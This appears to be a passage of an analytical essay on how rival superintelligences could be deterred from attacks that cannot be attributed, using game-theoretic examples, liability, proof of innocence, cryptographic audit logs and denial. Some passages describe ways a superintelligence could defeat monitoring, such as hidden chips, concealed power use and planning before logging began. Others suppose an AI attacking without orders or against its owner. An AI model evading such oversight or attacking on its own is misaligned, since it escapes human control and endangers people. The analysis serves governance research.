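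Suppose an owner can spend 5 to cut the chance of its AI attacking without orders from 10% to 2%. If the owner would lose 100 after such an attack, the precaution saves it 8 on average and is worth taking. But an owner with only 50 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it at most 4 and isn't worth taking. Weil proposes charging owners extra damages, while they can still pay, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

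Liability deters attacks only if it falls on whoever decides to attack. A superintelligence acting for itself may not care what happens to its owner, or might attack to get its owner destroyed. The owner would still have a reason to be careful, but that helps only if the owner can control the machine. Heavy liability could also discourage confessions. OpenAI admitted within days that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but an owner facing ruin might have kept quiet.

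Holding the host state responsible is easier to exploit, because an attacker can rent or hijack computers in the country it wants to frame. Baliga and colleagues rejected Clarke and Knake's version of this rule because a server's location is weak evidence of who attacked. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye 2017) discusses a milder rule, under which states have to provide forensic help when an attack comes from their territory. A host that had been framed could then clear itself by cooperating, and only a host that refused would look guilty.

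### Punishing every suspect

A victim with no idea who attacked it could punish every suspect. But this does not deter a party that expects punishment whether or not it attacks, because r1 − r0 is then zero.

How close collective punishment comes to this depends on what the suspects expect of one another. Suppose the victim punishes all of them after any attack, and each of a suspect's m fellow suspects has a probability q of attacking. If the suspect attacks, its punishment is certain, so r1 is 1. If it does not, it escapes only when all the others hold back too, so r0 is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. The difference is

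r1 − r0 = (1 − q)ᵐ.

| Fellow suspects | Each attacks with probability 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 98 | 0.37 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |

If a suspect gains 30 from attacking and loses 100 from being punished, it holds back as long as attacking would raise its chance of punishment by more than 30 percentage points. Collective punishment deters very well when every suspect expects the others to hold back. But if eight suspects each become 30% likely to attack, the rest would probably be punished anyway, so they have little reason not to attack too.

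In Baliga and colleagues' model, mistrust alone cannot start such a wave of attacks, because the victim judges each suspect's guilt relative to the others'. A victim that punishes everyone loses this protection. Accidents weaken deterrence further. If there is a 20% chance of a natural disaster that looks like an attack, every figure in the table falls by a fifth.

The threat is also hard to believe. With nine equally likely suspects, carrying it out would mean attacking eight innocent parties that could hit back. All nine would also have a reason to disarm the party making the threat before any attack took place. And a party missing from the list of suspects could get every rival on it punished by launching a single attack. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids collective punishment of civilians in wartime, and destroying eight innocent powers to punish a ninth would be a far worse form of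 it.

A milder version makes more sense. The victim could restrict trade with all the suspects, or demand inspections, until the culprit is found. This does little harm to the innocent and gives them a reason to help.

### Proof of innocence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will usually do so. The seller with the best goods proves their quality first, because otherwise buyers would assume they were average. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who remain silent, so the next best seller offers proof too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from offering proof, and buyers correctly take its silence as a sign of low quality.

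The same reasoning can expose an attacker. Suppose the victim of an attack thinks A, B and C are equally likely to be guilty, and restricts trade with anyone it suspects. The attacker is C. A opens its records and clears itself. The victim now thinks B is 50% likely to be guilty, so B has even more reason to do the same. C cannot clear itself, so the victim can infer its guilt from its silence, without analysing any traces of the attack.

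Suspects must face some consequence for staying silent. If the victim had only a weapon it would not use below 75% confidence, A and B, each suspected with 33% confidence, would be safe and might not open their records. Three other conditions must also hold.

The list of suspects must be complete. If an unknown party D carried out the attack, A, B and C all clear themselves, and the victim learns that its list was incomplete but has nobody to punish.

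Proof of innocence must be something a guilty party could not produce. Any party can claim to be innocent, so a bare denial counts for little. Forged records would be worse, because they could shift suspicion onto a party that had told the truth.

Innocent suspects must also care more about clearing their name than about keeping their secrets. B might be innocent but stay silent because its records would reveal its own spying or the weak points in its defences. B and C would then each appear 50% likely to be guilty, which protects C, the real attacker.

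A small departure from these conditions can lead a victim to punish the wrong party. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unknown party was responsible and an 80% chance, split equally, that it was A, B or C. A and B clear themselves, and C stays silent. If innocent parties always spoke up, C would certainly be guilty. If 30% of them would stay silent to protect a secret, C is 82% likely to be guilty. A victim that retaliates when it is at least 75% confident would then punish C, and in nearly one such case in five C would be innocent. If 70% would stay silent, the probability of C's guilt falls to 66% and the victim would not retaliate.

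Iraq's biological weapons programme is a real case of a state failing to prove its innocence. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the programme's facilities had effectively been destroyed by 1996. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because an Iraqi defector had described mobile weapons laboratories that never existed. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the consequences of obstructing inspectors.

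Iraq's denials were harder to believe because it had once had a programme, but countries that never had one attract suspicion too. The introduction to the same collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, which found that 18 had probably never had a programme.

### Could a superintelligence show what it had not done?

A person can prove innocence with an alibi because nobody can be in two places at once. A superintelligence might be running thousands of copies, so it would have to account for all of them.

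Proving that it had no means of attack would be even harder. Nye considers it "virtually impossible" to verify that a state has no stockpile of cyber weapons, and adds that the state could quickly rebuild one anyway. A weapon may differ from a harmless program by a single line of code.

Outside observation helps only a little. Bertherat and colleagues list public sources that could reveal a biological weapons programme, including scientific papers, company purchases, social media posts and reports of unusual outbreaks. They think none of these is likely to provide conclusive proof on its own. States are also unlikely to trust findings from organisations in countries they regard as adversaries.

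Researchers have begun to design stronger checks for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. At the time, most of the technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

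In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI development together, which would require similar monitoring. One of the about 400 research questions in their agenda is how governments can monitor the computing power they know about. This doesn't cover the harder problem of computing power they don't know about.

Cryptography could help a superintelligence clear itself of an attack while keeping its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. Suppose a superintelligence logs everything its chips do and publishes a short code each day that would expose any later change to the log. After an attack, it could prove that the log contained no trace of a particular virus or target. Such proofs already exist for AI on a small scale. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li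 and Zhang took less than 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed an input correctly.

The proof covers only what is in the log. If a superintelligence uses unmonitored chips to plan an attack, its official log will be genuine, and complete as far as inspectors can check, but it won't show the planning. The attacker may also have planned the attack before monitoring began, or described it in terms that the search doesn't recognise.

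These methods are better at ruling out large activities than small ones. Training a powerful new model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide, but planning an attack might take very few. If a data centre uses 100 megawatts and inspectors can measure its consumption to within 1%, its operator could hide a megawatt, enough to run about 700 chips that use 1.4 kilowatts each. That is probably too few to train a rival superintelligence, but it could be plenty to plan a sabotage campaign.

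Monitoring a computer also reveals little about what happens in a laboratory or a port. To prove it had not released a pathogen, a superintelligence would have to account for its DNA synthesisers, its robots and anyone it had paid.

Imperfect checks can still be useful. Suppose an innocent suspect would pass an audit 95% of the time, and a guilty one would pass it 30% of the time by hiding the evidence. If a suspect initially has a 33% probability of guilt, passing lowers it to 14%. This is far from proof of innocence, but it could keep a victim from retaliating against the wrong party.

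A superintelligence might still refuse an audit because the inspectors would learn how to attack it. Barnett and Scher describe the same tension in the idea of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage. Security would have to keep terrorists out while letting rival states see how far each project had got. An audit arrangement agreed before any attack would have a better chance than one demanded afterwards, because everybody would be giving up the same secrets and a party that refused to join would attract suspicion early.

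### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial can work without identifying the attacker, because a good defence can block an attack whoever launches it. Nye notes that defences can also use up an attacker's time and resources, and that a victim's ability to recover quickly makes an attack look futile. Good defences defeat most unsophisticated attackers, but he expects at least some operations by major powers to get through.

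Nye also mentions that a victim can penalise an unknown attacker by publishing the attacker's code. Everybody can then repair the software flaw it exploits, and the attacker loses an expensive weapon that it might have used again. If an attack gains 30 but exposes a tool worth 20, the net gain falls to 10, even though nobody knows who the attacker is. This would not deter an attacker that needed to use the tool only once.

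An attacker that does not fear punishment holds back only if an attempt uses more resources than it gains on average. If an attempt uses 5 units of resources and success gains 60, the chance of success must be below about 8% to deter it. Even that is not enough if the attacker can learn from its failures or find methods that use fewer resources. With an 8% chance each time, ten independent attempts have a 57% chance of at least one success. Attribution and denial therefore work better together, because an attacker that fears exposure cannot keep trying.

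The victim also has to guard against every kind of attack, because the attacker needs only one that works. If there are 20 possible routes and the victim has a 99% chance of having secured each, there is still an 18% chance that at least one is open. Attackers also adapt to defences. When the superpowers developed missile defences during the Cold War, they also developed decoys and missiles with several warheads.

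Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that relying on denial to deter biological attacks could make them more likely. Denial would require rapid detection, a resilient health system, quick vaccine production, good coordination and a cooperative public, and she thinks COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked them. American officials said that manufacturers could produce 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days, enough for fewer than 63 million people at two doses each. She warns that claiming to be ready while defences are weak could encourage enemies to develop biological weapons, and that they could mistake defensive research for a weapons programme.

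She would rather persuade states that biological weapons are not worth developing. Iraq spent two decades on them with meagre results, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed at every stage, largely because both lacked the expertise. This argument is convincing for most human groups but much less so for a superintelligence, which would presumably have that expertise. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defence can keep up, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, make attack much easier than defence.

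Machines may be easier to protect than people, because a superintelligence can keep spare copies of itself in many places and the copies don't need vaccines. But a superintelligence that serves humans must protect them too, so most of the weaknesses that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes still apply to it.

### Attacks that hurt the attacker

An attacker may also hold back because a successful attack would hurt it too. Nye calls this entanglement. In 2009, China's army urged the government to sell some of the country's dollar holdings to punish the United States for supplying arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be very costly for China, and the government took its advice. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would likewise damage China's own economy, whether or not anyone identified the attacker.

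North Korea would have less to lose because it trades so little. Economic dependence can also provoke an attack. Nye observes that trade did not stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor, and that an American embargo had made Japan's leaders fear economic strangulation.

Superintelligences that shared chip factories and power grids would all suffer if these failed, which would give each a reason not to attack. But a superintelligence that feared its rivals would want its own factories and power supply, and building them would weaken that reason. Rivals that noticed could conclude that an attack was coming. Sharing infrastructure also does little to prevent a narrow attack, such as one that destroys a single rival and leaves the infrastructure intact.

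Nye's last mechanism is norms. A state that breaks a widely shared rule loses standing, and that loss can outweigh what it gained. In the 1950s, American military leaders advised President Eisenhower that defending positions in Vietnam and near Taiwan would require nuclear weapons. He refused, and seven decades without their use have made the norm against using them much stronger. For computer attacks, Nye recommends forbidding certain targets, such as civilian power systems in peacetime, rather than certain programs.

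Unlike denial and entanglement, norms need some attribution, because nobody can shun an unknown offender. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly kept developing biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. In a later article, *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye (2022) writes that the United States and its allies need to reinforce norms with other methods of deterrence. A norm can restrain a hidden attacker only if the attacker would obey it unobserved. A superintelligence that valued the rule would obey it, but its rivals would need a way to tell that it held that value.

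### Two, ten or a hundred rivals

The number of superintelligences affects each of these methods differently. To compare them, suppose that each party has a 10% chance of attacking and that an innocent party clears itself 90% of the time. Suppose also that removing all of its rivals would be worth 990 to an attacker, with each rival accounting for an equal share, and that each attempt to remove one reduces the attacker's payoff by 5.

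| | Two | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known parties that could frame the one blamed in advance | 0 | 8 | 98 |
| r1 − r0 if the victim punishes every suspect | 1 | 0.43 | practically 0 |
| Innocent suspects who fail to clear themselves, on average | 0 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Chance of success below which an attack does not pay | 0.5% | 4.5% | 50% |

With only two superintelligences, blaming one party in advance and punishing every suspect are the same policy, since the victim blames its only rival for everything. This could deter well if accidents and unknown parties were rare. However, an attacker would gain enormously by removing its only rival, so denial would have to be almost perfect, and a victim destroyed by the first attack could not carry out its threat. Proof of innocence would matter mainly for avoiding a war over an accident. Two parties could agree on inspections more easily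 than ten, but they would have no neutral inspector.

Proof of innocence works best with about ten parties. On average, fewer than one innocent party would remain under suspicion alongside the culprit, and those already cleared could help inspect the rest. Blaming one party in advance would be reckless, because eight others could exploit the arrangement. Collective punishment would still deter in this example, but only barely, and a little more mistrust would make it fail.

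With a hundred parties, about ten innocent ones would remain under suspicion, and the list of suspects would probably be incomplete. Punishing every suspect would be useless unless attacks were very rare. But an attacker gains little by removing one of 99 competitors, so even modest defences or a modest dependence on the victim could make an attack not worthwhile. This advantage disappears if one attack can destroy many rivals at once. A hundred parties are also more likely than two to include one that wants destruction for its own sake, and only denial would stop such a party.
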